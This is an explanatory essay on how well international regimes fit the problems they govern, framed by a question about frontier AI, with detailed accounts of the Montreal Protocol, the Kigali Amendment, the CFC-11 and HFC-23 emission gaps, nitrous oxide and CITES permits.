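# Problem-institution fit in international environmental and security regimes, and whether frontier AI fits them

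## What it means for an institution to fit a problem

Problem-institution fit is the degree to which the rules of an international agreement act on the activities and people that cause a problem. It can differ greatly between pollutants such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and fertiliser. CFCs, the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, thin the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light. A small number of chemical plants made them, so a government could cut emissions by regulating those plants. Fertiliser causes harm when rain washes the surplus off fields and into rivers that carry it to the sea, where it feeds algae. When the algae die, their rotting uses up the oxygen that fish need to live. Millions of farms each contribute a little to this. A cap on fertiliser at the factory would affect careful and careless farmers alike, while the harm depends on how much each farmer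 spreads, when, and on what soil.

Scholars of international politics have argued since the late 1990s that differences of this kind help explain why some treaties work. The argument is now also applied to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People who propose international rules for frontier AI often start from an existing agreement, such as one on nuclear material, and ask for something similar. Whether it makes sense to copy that agreement depends on why it worked.

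A regime is the treaty or treaties, rules, bodies and procedures by which states govern one issue. It is wider than any organisation. *Whither MEAs?* (von Moltke 2001), a paper on multilateral environmental agreements, uses "organisation" only for something with a charter, an office and employees, and "institution" for the rules of the game, such as marriage or property. An instrument is the specific rule a regime uses to change behaviour, such as a production limit or a trade permit. The control point is the stage in a chain of activity at which the rule applies, such as production, trade, use or release. Negotiators can choose among these stages. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues note in *Intergovernmental Institutions* that negotiators have regulated many harmful activities directly, but for endangered species, tropical timber and hazardous waste they have regulated only the trade.

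A problem's structure is the set of features that make it easier or harder to govern: who causes it, what incentives and alternatives they have, and how visibly they cause it. Pollution can come from a point source, which is one identifiable place such as a smelter, or from a diffuse source such as fertilised fields. A host regime is an existing regime to which states attach, or might attach, a new problem.

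### Young's four sources of misfit

The idea of fit owes most to the political scientist Oran Young. Mitchell (2012), in *Oran Young and international institutions*, credits him with many of the theories that explain why international environmental institutions form and when they have effects. Young (2002), in *Matching Institutions and Ecosystems*, starts from the seemingly obvious claim that a regime should fit the properties of the ecosystem it deals with. For example, a regime for salmon or geese cannot succeed if it leaves out a state that has jurisdiction over part of the migration route. People can in principle design institutions to fit, yet mismatches are common and often persist after everyone knows about them. Young traces these mismatches to four sources and proposes a remedy for each.

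Natural fluctuation is the simplest case. Rivers, fish stocks and rainfall vary from year to year, while rules often grant fixed amounts. In a dry year, fixed water rights can add up to more than the water available, and the Colorado and the Yellow River often run dry before they reach the sea. Young's remedy is an adjustable key, which gives each user a percentage of the year's flow or permitted catch. The total must still be set correctly. The international whaling regime regularly set its quotas too high in its early years, and dividing them into shares would not have protected the whales. Holders of fixed rights also tend to see a percentage as a loss and oppose it.

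Other systems change abruptly, and nobody can forecast the changes early enough to be useful. Young's main example is climate. Institutions move in small steps, such as a gradual cut in emissions or a marginal change in the allowed harvest. Young recommends adaptive management, which combines regular scientific assessment with a procedure for changing the rules quickly. His example is the ozone regime, whose members can speed up existing phase-outs without a fresh round of ratification. But he warns that rules that are easy to change are also easy for a lobby to change in its own favor, and he can imagine members who would rather accept the risk of sudden change than the risk of such lobbying.

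Special interests sometimes cause the misfit. In the nineteenth century, leaders in the western territories of the United States wanted enough settlers to qualify for statehood, and high office for themselves once it came. They promoted systems of land tenure unsuited to the region and defended them with the doctrine that "rain follows the plow". To counter such interests, Young suggests limited commitment periods, which force the parties to renegotiate every so many years and give critics a date to organise around. He finds few of them in international agreements. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets any consultative party call a review conference once the treaty has been in force for thirty years, but it does not require one, and no party had called one when Young was writing.

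Social and technological change matters most for any comparison with AI, because it can make a regime that once fitted well ineffective. Long-range stern trawlers overwhelmed North Atlantic fishing rules that had previously worked tolerably. A regime that merely registers satellite positions in geostationary orbit works while few states want them, but fails when demand exceeds supply. Change can also help: more efficient equipment may reduce pressure on the radio spectrum, so that it no longer needs elaborate sharing rules. The remedy here begins with monitoring, by which Young means tracking what people do, as distinct from assessing how the natural system behaves. A European programme called EMEP, which tracks industrial processes and the air pollution they cause, helped to shape the regime on long-range air pollution, but he calls the case unusual. Public money for monitoring is usually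 short, and private monitors are accused of bias. Detection also does not guarantee a response, as the collapse of the cod off eastern Canada in the 1990s showed.

Young gives two general explanations for why institutions resist correction even when the misfit is obvious. The first is free-riding, since a better regime benefits everybody, including those who did nothing to bring it about, and so each state has a reason to leave the effort to others. The second is that existing arrangements become part of people's identity. Ranchers who graze cattle on public land build the value of that right into the price of their ranches, and indigenous peoples defend subsistence hunting as part of who they are. Reform then requires people to redefine themselves, which is much harder than accepting a new burden. Young's one concrete proposal was a joint United Nations programme for environmental observation,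 monitoring and assessment, costing about 10 million dollars a year. He conceded that it would do little about this resistance.

### Fit to an ecosystem and fit to an activity

Young (2002) asked whether a regime fits an ecosystem's boundaries, rhythms and unpredictability. A separate question is whether an instrument fits the activity that causes the harm, and the two answers may differ. A fisheries commission could fit the ecosystem well by including every state along a stock's migration route and resetting the permitted catch each year. But if its inspectors count only the fish that crews land in port, and the crews throw half the catch back dead, the instrument fits the fishing poorly because half the fish killed go uncounted.

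For borrowing a rule from one field for another, the relevant sense of fit is the match between instrument and activity. Von Moltke uses a similar sense. He holds that the effectiveness of a regime, economic or environmental, depends above all on the fit between the structure of the problem and the institutions the regime uses, and that organisational design is secondary. Two problems with the same subject may therefore need quite different rules. Ozone depletion and climate change both concern the atmosphere, but von Moltke warned in 2001 against the widespread assumption that the ozone regime could serve as the model for climate, a far more complex problem whose remedies burden the world economy much more.

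The literature has not kept the two senses separate. By 2008 Young's own wording had widened to say that arrangements must match "the defining features of the problems they address" (quoted in Farrell and Thiel 2013, *Nudging Evolution?*), which could mean almost anything about a problem. Vatn and Vedeld (2012), in *Fit, Interplay, and Scale*, admire Young's work and grant that his concepts have practical appeal, but they find problems with the definitions. They say that fit overlaps with interplay (how institutions affect one another) and scale (how things differ between, say, a local and a global system), and that this becomes a problem when researchers apply the concepts to cases. DeCaro and Stokes (2013), in *Public Participation and Institutional Fit*, likewise complain that the concept leaves unclear what a good fit is and how to diagnose it. Daniel Bromley, whose objection Farrell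 and Thiel report, goes further. He argues that the idea contains ecologists' unacknowledged values, and that nobody can permanently declare an arrangement fit because societies and ecosystems change each other.

These criticisms are strongest where fit means harmony with an ecosystem, because somebody then has to decide what the ecosystem is for. Limiting the term to instruments and activities avoids some of this difficulty, because a treaty usually states what it is meant to prevent, and one can list the activities that cause that harm and check which of them its rules reach. The narrower definition does not settle whether the stated aim was worth having or ambitious enough. Fit also cannot explain a regime's success if the regime is judged well fitted because it succeeded. The judgement has to rest on facts that predate the results, such as who made the gas, how many plants there were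 and what the rule covered.

### Mitchell's four dimensions of problem structure

Judging whether a rule fits a problem requires describing the problem as carefully as the rule. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, sorts the features of a problem into incentives, capacities, information and norms.

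States' incentives vary with the type of problem. In a coordination problem, states want a common rule and gain little by breaking it. Overfishing on the high seas is a collaboration problem, in which every fleet does better if all hold back, but each does better still if it alone cheats. In an upstream/downstream problem, one state causes harm that another suffers, so the upstream state has no reason of its own to stop. Mitchell expects institutions to be designed accordingly, with close monitoring for the last two types, sanctions for collaboration problems and rewards for upstream/downstream ones. He also expects compliance to be highest in coordination problems, lower in collaboration problems and lowest in upstream/downstream problems. Mitchell and colleagues credit rewards for the success of the 1911 fur seal treaty, under which Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to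 stop their harvests entirely.

Some states do harm because they lack the means to stop. Many developing countries would gain from protecting endangered species, which attract tourists, but fail to do so because they don't have enough money or trained officials. Sanctions provide neither, so a regime that relies on them fits this problem badly, and one that pays for training and staff fits it better.

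Information covers both what scientists know about the problem and how easily states can see what others are doing. Oil spilt at sea is easier to observe than chemicals. Pollution from a single outlet is easier to trace than runoff, which makes it easier to agree on who is responsible. Mitchell expects states to do more of what they can hide from others, and monitoring clauses to be more elaborate as a result. Scientific uncertainty makes states slower to act but more willing to build research bodies into the regime.

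The last dimension is norms, the views people already hold about the behaviour. States accept stricter rules and are less inclined to offend when most people already think the behaviour is wrong. If custom supports the behaviour, a treaty has to work against that custom. Some wildlife agreements ban hunting a species, some restrict it severely and some only manage it, and these differences reflect what people care about as well as how rare the animal is.

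Mitchell does not claim that the four features are exhaustive, and one he leaves out, the number of actors, may matter most for choosing a control point. He quotes an earlier comparison by the political scientist Harold Jacobson and the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss, who found the wildlife convention much harder to enforce than the ozone agreement, partly because millions of individuals could take part in illegal wildlife trade while few facilities make ozone-depleting substances. The number of actors also influenced how states designed the two agreements, so it is hard to tell how much of an agreement's success comes from good design and how much from an easier problem.

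### Leaving out too much, and taking on too much

A regime can cover the right activity and still fail because its founders defined the problem too narrowly or too broadly. Young and Stokke (2020), in *Why is it hard to solve environmental problems?*, call these dangers institutional reductionism and institutional overload, and place them at opposite ends of one scale. They count a regime as successful if it solves, or at least substantially eases, the problem that led to its creation.

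Reductionism begins with a reasonable wish to make negotiation manageable. Officials focus on one fish stock, one jurisdiction and one aim, the largest catch the stock can sustain, and they agree on quotas that hold. But the nets may also bring up other species or wreck coral, or fertiliser from distant farms may create a dead zone in the fishing ground, and the rules cover none of this. In the north-east Atlantic, for example, one commission manages high-seas fishing and another, OSPAR, protects the marine environment. OSPAR's founding convention keeps it out of fisheries management. When OSPAR raised the damage that bottom trawling does to cold-water reefs, the fisheries commission replied that international limits on fishing were its responsibility alone. OSPAR knew the most about protecting areas of sea but had no say over fishing, the activity most likely to ruin them.

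Giving OSPAR power over fishing would have risked the opposite failure, overload. States provide fisheries bodies with research and inspectors partly because they trust those bodies' priorities, and some would have refused to give the same authority to an environmental commission. The fisheries commission eventually aligned its closed areas with OSPAR's protected areas without either body giving up any powers. Overload comes from adding issues or members until the parties cannot agree, or agree on something nobody can administer. Young and Stokke count the 2009 climate conference among the stalemates. But adding members can also be necessary. Five coastal states first tried to settle fishing in the central Arctic Ocean among themselves, found that this was not enough, and brought in four more states and the European Union while deliberately keeping others out.

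An existing regime always risks overload when it takes on a new problem. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, some people proposed boycotting Arctic Council meetings held in Russia. Young and Stokke argue that this would have burdened a modest cooperative body with a dispute it could not settle, making it less useful without changing Russia's behavior. They support their argument with cases and a hypothesis about what success requires, but no statistical test, and their advice to avoid the extremes does not tell a negotiator where the middle is. Still, their argument is a reason to ask what an existing regime would have to stop doing well in order to take on something new.

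### Four questions to put to a regime

Regimes as unlike each other as those for refrigerant gases and for plutonium become comparable if one asks the same things of each.

1. What does the instrument control? It may be a substance, an object, a piece of equipment or a way of behaving, and this is often some distance from the harm itself.
2. At which stage does it apply: making, trading, using or releasing?
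3. How many actors must it reach at that stage? The number that counts is the number at the control point, which can be tiny even when those who cause the harm are many. Millions of people owned refrigerators that contained CFCs, and only a few firms made the gas.
4. What escapes? Some of the harm may come from activities the rule does not cover, from states that never joined, or from substitutes and techniques that did not exist when the negotiators wrote it.

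The last of the four questions is the hardest to answer from a treaty's text, and the answer can change while the text stays the same, as it did when the trawlers arrived. How much activity outside its rules a regime can tolerate also depends on the harm. If a tenth of the world's production of an ozone-depleting gas continued outside the rules, the ozone layer would still get most of the benefit, but one bomb's worth of missing plutonium would be a serious danger even if inspectors had accounted for all the rest.

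## Limits on making and using ozone-depleting gases and HFCs

Governments phased out CFC production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which grew out of the Vienna Convention of 1985. In the Convention, states promised to protect the ozone layer and share research but agreed on no cuts. Every state has since joined both treaties. The Protocol's members, called parties, limit how much of each gas they make and how much they put on their own markets, since a gas that nobody makes cannot leak. Very few of the Protocol's rules cover emissions directly.

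### How the treaty counts a gas

The Montreal Protocol limits only the gases on its list. In 1987 the list had five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. The parties later added solvents such as carbon tetrachloride, the fumigant methyl bromide, and the HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons), which do less damage than CFCs and temporarily replaced them. The list now includes about a hundred ozone-depleting substances.

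Each substance has a weight, its ozone-depleting potential, which is the ozone loss that a kilogram of the gas causes divided by the loss that a kilogram of CFC-11 causes. CFC-11 therefore has a weight of 1, while halon-1301 has a weight of 10 and HCFC-22, long the standard gas in air conditioners, has a weight of 0.055. By this measure, one tonne of halon-1301 is equivalent to about 180 tonnes of HCFC-22, though the two fall under separate limits because the parties set limits group by group. A government can swap one CFC for another within a group, but it cannot offset extra CFCs by cutting halons.

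The treaty then limits two quantities for each country. One is production. The other is consumption, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1*, the current text as the treaty's administrative office publishes it, defines by a sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

"Consumption" here means supply to the home market, calculated as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, imports 200 and exports 500 has consumed 700 tonnes, even if half of that is still in a warehouse. Officials can calculate this from figures supplied by a few chemical plants and customs, without tracking who bought refrigerators or when they leaked. A limit on production alone would let a country without factories import as much as it liked, and a limit on consumption alone would let a country with factories go on producing for export.

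The parties' original schedule froze CFCs at their 1986 level and halved them by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries whose consumption was under 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step by ten years.

### Trade with outsiders, money, and changes to the schedule

Limits that applied only to members would have given firms a reason to move production to non-members. Article 4 of the Protocol therefore required parties to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. From 1993 a party also could not subtract exports to non-parties when it calculated its consumption. The parties extended the import ban to a list of products that contain the gases, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent.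 They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell how a board had been cleaned. Unlike the permits that other treaties use to control trade in wildlife or waste, these bans were mainly meant to make staying outside the Protocol expensive.

Developing countries had a different reason to hold back, the cost of converting their factories. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. For example, if a refrigerator production line that uses a substitute gas costs more to build than one that uses CFC-12, the Fund can cover the difference. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the spending.

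The Fund is now under strain. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a body of outside experts, estimated that the Fund needs between 1.230 and 1.692 billion dollars for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026). The parties met in Kigali in November 2026 and agreed on 695 million, 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate. The Ozone Secretariat reports that 335 million of this is left over from earlier years. The total is also well below the 965 million for 2024–2026, which was a record according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The United States argued a year before the Kigali meeting that the record sum was too high, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that follows the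 talks. The panel expects needs to stay above a billion dollars for 2030–2032.

Young singled out the treaty's procedure for changing its schedule as a remedy for misfit. To add a new gas, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. But they can tighten the limits on a gas already listed by adopting an adjustment, which binds every party six months after the official notice, including those that voted against it. The parties must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If that fails, it needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. Requiring both majorities gives some protection against capture by lobbies, which worried Young.

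The parties did much of the tightening through adjustments. In London in 1990 they turned the 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Some adjustments were very small. The ceiling on a developed country's HCFCs depends partly on a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption, and the Seventh Meeting lowered that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. In 2007 the parties brought the HCFC phase-out forward by ten years.

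### The Kigali Amendment

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which contain no chlorine or bromine and so do not harm the ozone layer, but are strong greenhouse gases. In Kigali in 2016, the parties added HFCs to the Protocol in a new Annex F. They kept the definitions of production and consumption but had to change the weight, because HFCs have an ozone-depleting potential of zero and would not have counted against a country's allowance. They used global warming potential instead, which is the heat a tonne of the gas traps over a hundred years relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide.

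HFC-134a, the gas in most car air conditioners built since the 1990s, has a weight of 1,430. Suppose a developed country makes 10,000 tonnes of it in a year, imports 1,000 and exports 3,000:

10,000 + 1,000 − 3,000 = 8,000 tonnes consumed

8,000 × 1,430 = 11.44 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent

Suppose that this is also the country's baseline. (The real baseline averages the HFC figures for 2011–2013 and adds an allowance for HCFCs.) Most developed countries must cut by 40 per cent from 2024, 70 per cent from 2029 and 85 per cent from 2036. The last step leaves the country 1.716 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. That would cover 1,200 tonnes of HFC-134a, about 2,500 tonnes of HFC-32 (weight 675) or about 13,800 tonnes of HFC-152a (weight 124). With HFC-152a, its industry would be selling more refrigerant by mass than before the cuts began. HFC-152a burns easily, so it cannot simply replace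 HFC-134a in existing equipment, but the weights still give countries a reason to change gases as well as cut quantities.

Most developing countries froze their HFC consumption in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group, which includes India and several hot countries around the Gulf, freezes its consumption in 2028 and must cut it by 85 per cent by 2047. No country has to reach zero. This fits Mitchell's observation that states tend to ban a harmful activity when they have reasonably priced alternatives and otherwise only limit it. For some uses of HFCs, the alternatives are still expensive, flammable or toxic.

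### Why the rule suited the gases, and what it has achieved

Few firms made CFCs when the talks began. The American company DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's total, and large chemical firms in Europe, Japan, North America and the Soviet Union supplied most of the rest.

Those same firms could also make the replacements. A company that lost its CFC business could sell HCFCs and HFCs, usually at a higher price, and a ban that also applied to its rivals protected that new market. Cheaper options existed too, such as hydrocarbons in spray cans. When the parties turned to HFCs, they dealt largely with the same companies and customs codes, through national offices that the Multilateral Fund had already paid to set up. The new gases were made in the same kind of plant as the old ones and used in the same kinds of machine. These similarities allowed the parties to extend the accounting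 to HFCs, which do not deplete ozone, but it remains unclear how much of the success came from the problem being easy.

By the Ozone Secretariat's count, the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer responds slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. If present policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The size of the hole in a single year can be a poor guide to the recovery. The Antarctic hole of 2025 was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade, which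 scientists attribute to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that keeps the air over the pole cold. The 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000, Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, said in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

The Kigali Amendment had 169 ratifications in November 2025 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVII/17*, 2025) and 176 a year later (allAfrica, *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*, 2026). The 22 parties that have not ratified include Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine, but none of the large producers of HFCs. The ban on trading HFCs with non-parties, which takes effect in 2033, gives them some reason to ratify soon. The Fund has approved 91 first-stage national plans for cutting HFCs, and the United Nations Environment Programme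 says this funding has helped avoid more than 78 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent so far.

Estimates of the warming avoided depend on what would have happened otherwise. The 2022 assessment, quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows Ozone Layer Recovery Effort 'Sets a Precedent'*, estimates that complying with the Kigali Amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. It estimates that the older cuts in ozone-depleting gases will avoid 0.5 to 1°C by mid-century, but this is compared with what it calls an extreme scenario, in which use of those gases would have grown by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year. The figure of "up to one degree" that officials often use for the Kigali Amendment includes gains from more efficient air conditioners, which the amendment does not require.

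### Gas that the accounts leave out

The treaty's definition of a controlled substance excludes gas inside manufactured products, so its limits do not cover the CFC-12 in an old refrigerator or the CFC-11 in wall foam, although both will eventually leak out. Researchers call these stocks banks. Governments counted the gas once, as consumption, in the year it was sold, and the treaty does not require anyone to collect it afterwards. In a 2006 report, scientists projected that chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would fall back to 1980 levels in 2049, but in the 2022 report they projected 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* lists leaks from old equipment among the reasons, along with changes in the models. The Fund now helps 127 developing countries collect and destroy used gas. This work is slow because the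 gas must be controlled in millions of machines instead of at factories.

Feedstock, the gas that a chemical plant uses up in making something else, is a bigger gap. Carbon tetrachloride, for example, can be turned into another product. The 1987 text made no allowance for feedstock, but the current definition of production subtracts any amount used entirely for this purpose. This was sensible at the time, because gas that a reaction destroys cannot reach the air, and the experts assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape and that production for feedstock would shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, found both assumptions wrong. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), which summarises their results, feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about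 3.6 per cent escapes. Together, these make emissions roughly nineteen times what they would be at the assumed rate and the volumes of 2000.

If feedstock emissions stay at their current rate, Reimann and colleagues expect the recovery of the ozone layer at middle latitudes to be delayed by about seven years (range six to eleven), to around 2073. Their starting point of 2066 is much later than the 2040 date for ozone itself because it fits the chlorine measure. The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* adds that by mid-century these leaks would have the same warming effect as 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The Montreal Protocol could cover these emissions without much redesign, since they come from a limited number of chemical plants. The parties would have to start counting the leaks, and firms that have so far bought feedstock without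 limit would have to pay for better seals or other processes.

Methyl bromide has a different kind of exemption. The parties phased out farmers' use of it to kill soil pests, but still allow it for treating goods in quarantine or just before shipment, because the importing country may require it. China had to end other uses by 2015 but obtained further exemptions for growing ginger until 2018. *Pollution Characteristics and Assessment of Carcinogenic and Non-Carcinogenic Risks*, a study of the air in Mianyang, Sichuan, found the gas at more than three times its global background level. Possible causes include past fumigation and emissions from rapeseed crops and from burning straw and wood. Air measurements cannot easily separate permitted uses, forbidden uses and sources that the treaty never covered.

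### HFC-23, a gas that nobody sets out to make

HFC-23 forms as waste when a plant makes HCFC-22, typically two or three kilograms for every hundred kilograms of HCFC-22. Its global warming potential is 14,800, the highest of any HFC on the list. Limiting production for sale does little to reduce it because hardly anybody wants to buy it. Phasing out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant will not remove the source either, because the feedstock exemption lets manufacturers keep using HCFC-22 to make non-stick plastics.

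The climate treaties first used financial incentives to reduce HFC-23 emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, firms in developing countries could earn carbon credits by burning their HFC-23. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of burning it that some plants had a reason to make extra HCFC-22 just to produce more HFC-23. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. The Kigali Amendment later took a more direct approach, requiring parties to destroy HFC-23 from their plants as far as practicable with approved technology. Because this rule covers releases, someone must check whether the incinerators are running, a difficulty that the rest of the treaty mostly avoids.

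The evidence suggests that many of the reported cuts in HFC-23 emissions were not made. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley and colleagues, 2020) compared measurements of the air with what governments had reported. China and India had announced programmes that should have brought world emissions down to about 2,400 tonnes by 2017. The measurements implied 15,900 tonnes in 2018, more than in any earlier year. The gap of some 13,500 tonnes equals about 200 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or two and a half times the total that the Fund's HFC spending had helped to avoid by 2026. Emissions have fallen since, but the Environmental Investigation Agency said after the 2025 meeting that they were still well above the reported figures.

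The parties have discussed the gap at three consecutive annual meetings. In 2026 they encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked the treaty's scientists for more analysis. They also approved steam plasma arc as a new method for destroying the gas. None of these measures requires governments to allow plant inspections.

### The illegal CFC-11

By 2010 every country should have stopped making CFC-11 except for exempted uses, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam would keep leaking the gas, but scientists still expected its concentration in the air to fall steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American oceanic and atmospheric agency, and his colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration had fallen about half as fast after 2012 as before.

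Scientists can calculate emissions of CFC-11 from its concentration in the air. The gas survives there for about fifty years, so roughly a fiftieth of it disappears each year. If the total falls by less than that, new emissions make up the difference. Montzka and colleagues calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, with an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes either way. The concentration had also risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, which placed the source in the north, and other pollutants arriving with the gas at a station in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

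Journalists and campaigners looked for the users. Later in 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency said that eighteen companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, because it was cheaper than the legal gases and worked better. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) then located emissions independently, using continuous records from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Readings at the two stations spiked when the wind blew from the Chinese mainland. The researchers ran models of the wind backwards to estimate how much gas each region must have released to produce those spikes. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per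 cent of the global rise. The source of the remainder is uncertain because the two stations could not detect emissions from western China or most of the rest of the world.

China inspected foam makers and prosecuted offenders, and emissions fell quickly. By 2019 global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes to about 52,000, close to their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for more than half of the drop.

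The lasting damage depends on how much foam the factories made, since foam holds most of its gas for years. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* modelled different uses of the gas. If the factories had used it in a way that releases it at once, such as a solvent, the effect on ozone would be small. If they had used it to make foam, production would have been about six times the extra emissions, and the ozone hole would recover two years later even if production ended over the following decade. The investigators' evidence favours foam, though production seems to have ended much sooner than in that scenario.

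Enforcement relied on how detectable CFC-11 is. The gas has almost no natural source and lasts long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere, so a few dozen stations can detect a few thousand extra tonnes in global emissions. The stations cannot identify the factory responsible, and they can identify the region only when one of them is downwind of it. Delegates in Kigali in 2026 discussed adding stations where there are few, mainly in the global South, but they could not agree on how host countries would run them and took no decision. They also could not agree on a proposal from the African countries against illegal trade in refrigerants.

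### Nitrous oxide

Nitrous oxide, an important ozone-depleting gas, has never been on the Montreal Protocol's list of controlled substances. Ravishankara, Daniel and Portmann (2009), in *Nitrous Oxide (N2O)*, calculated its ozone-depleting potential as 0.017, so a tonne destroys as much ozone as 17 kilograms of CFC-11. But human activity releases roughly ten million tonnes a year, equivalent to about 170,000 tonnes of CFC-11, or more than three times the CFC-11 emitted in 2019. Most of it comes from farming, because soil bacteria turn part of the nitrogen in fertiliser and manure into nitrous oxide. The amount varies with the weather, the soil and when the fertiliser or manure is applied.

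Kanter and colleagues (2013), in *A post-Kyoto partner*, examined whether the ozone treaties could be used to regulate nitrous oxide. They called it the largest remaining human threat to the ozone layer and found clear legal routes for regulating it, since the Vienna Convention covers whatever harms the layer. Emissions can be cut, including on farms, where better timing and new kinds of fertiliser can help. Some governments already have policies on nitrogen pollution that the parties could build on, and cuts would also bring cleaner water and less warming. The climate negotiations were going badly at the time, which made a second route for regulating the gas attractive.

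But they also raised food security and equity as difficulties. Farmers can stop using a CFC refrigerator but cannot stop using nitrogen, and many in Africa use too little of it to get a decent harvest. A percentage cut from past levels, the method that worked for CFCs, would hold these farmers to their present low yields, so any schedule would have to let them use more. Listing nitrous oxide might also have taken it out of the climate treaties, because the United Nations climate convention covers greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol". Kanter and colleagues thought that the two regimes could share authority, and the Kigali Amendment has since provided one way to do this, with a clause that keeps HFCs within the climate commitments.

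The accounting is a more serious obstacle. Production plus imports minus exports measures gas that somebody makes and sells, but almost nobody sells nitrous oxide, apart from small amounts for anaesthetics and whipped cream. Fields emit it without anyone selling it. A limit on fertiliser at the factory would be as blunt here as it is against runoff, because a tonne of fertiliser does not produce a fixed amount of nitrous oxide, whereas a tonne of HFC-134a has a fixed carbon dioxide equivalent. A modest share of emissions comes from plants that make nitric acid and adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. These plants are few and can destroy the gas in their exhaust, so the parties could treat them as they treat plants that emit HFC-23.

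KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that campaign groups at the 2026 Kigali meeting listed nitrous oxide among emerging threats. For nitrous oxide from farms, the ozone regime could offer its scientific panels and perhaps its Fund, but the parties had just given the Fund little more than half of the lowest estimate of what its existing work needs.

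## Permits for wildlife, waste and other traded goods

For endangered wildlife and hazardous waste, states left most of the harmful activity to national law and agreed on rules for what crosses a border. Customs posts are a convenient place to enforce these rules because goods already stop there and carry papers. Such rules fit a problem only if cross-border trade drives the harm, since they do not cover goods sold domestically. Customs officers must also be able to tell controlled goods from other goods. Export controls on software cannot rely on customs posts, because a file can leave a country over a network.

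### How CITES works

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) came into force in 1975. It now covers about 39,000 species, 85 per cent of them plants, in three appendices. Appendix I lists nearly 1,100 species that face extinction, such as the tiger, and the parties prohibit commercial international trade in them. Appendix II lists about 37,000 species whose international trade requires a permit. Appendix III lists species for which a country that already regulates trade wants other countries' help.

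To export wild orchids listed in Appendix II, a nursery needs an export permit, which its government may issue only after making two findings. The legal acquisition finding is that the plants were collected legally. The non-detriment finding is that the export will not harm the wild population, which requires some knowledge of how many plants are left and how many are dug up each year. Customs officers then compare the permit with the shipment. For an Appendix I species, the importing country must also make its own non-detriment finding and issue a permit. These rules might let a zoo import a tiger but would not let a dealer import tiger skins.

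The non-detriment finding is the part of the CITES permit process that protects the species, but for Appendix II species the exporting country makes the finding alone, and it earns money from the export. As a partial remedy, CITES's scientific committees can review heavily traded species, and the parties can suspend trade with a country that ignores the committees' advice.

The parties meet about every three years to change the lists, by consensus or by a two-thirds vote. Only a party can propose a change, so campaign groups often draft proposals and look for a government willing to submit them. Famous animals attract support. Challender, Cremona and colleagues describe the results as unsystematic in *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List* (2023). A party that loses a vote can enter a reservation, which exempts it from the listing.

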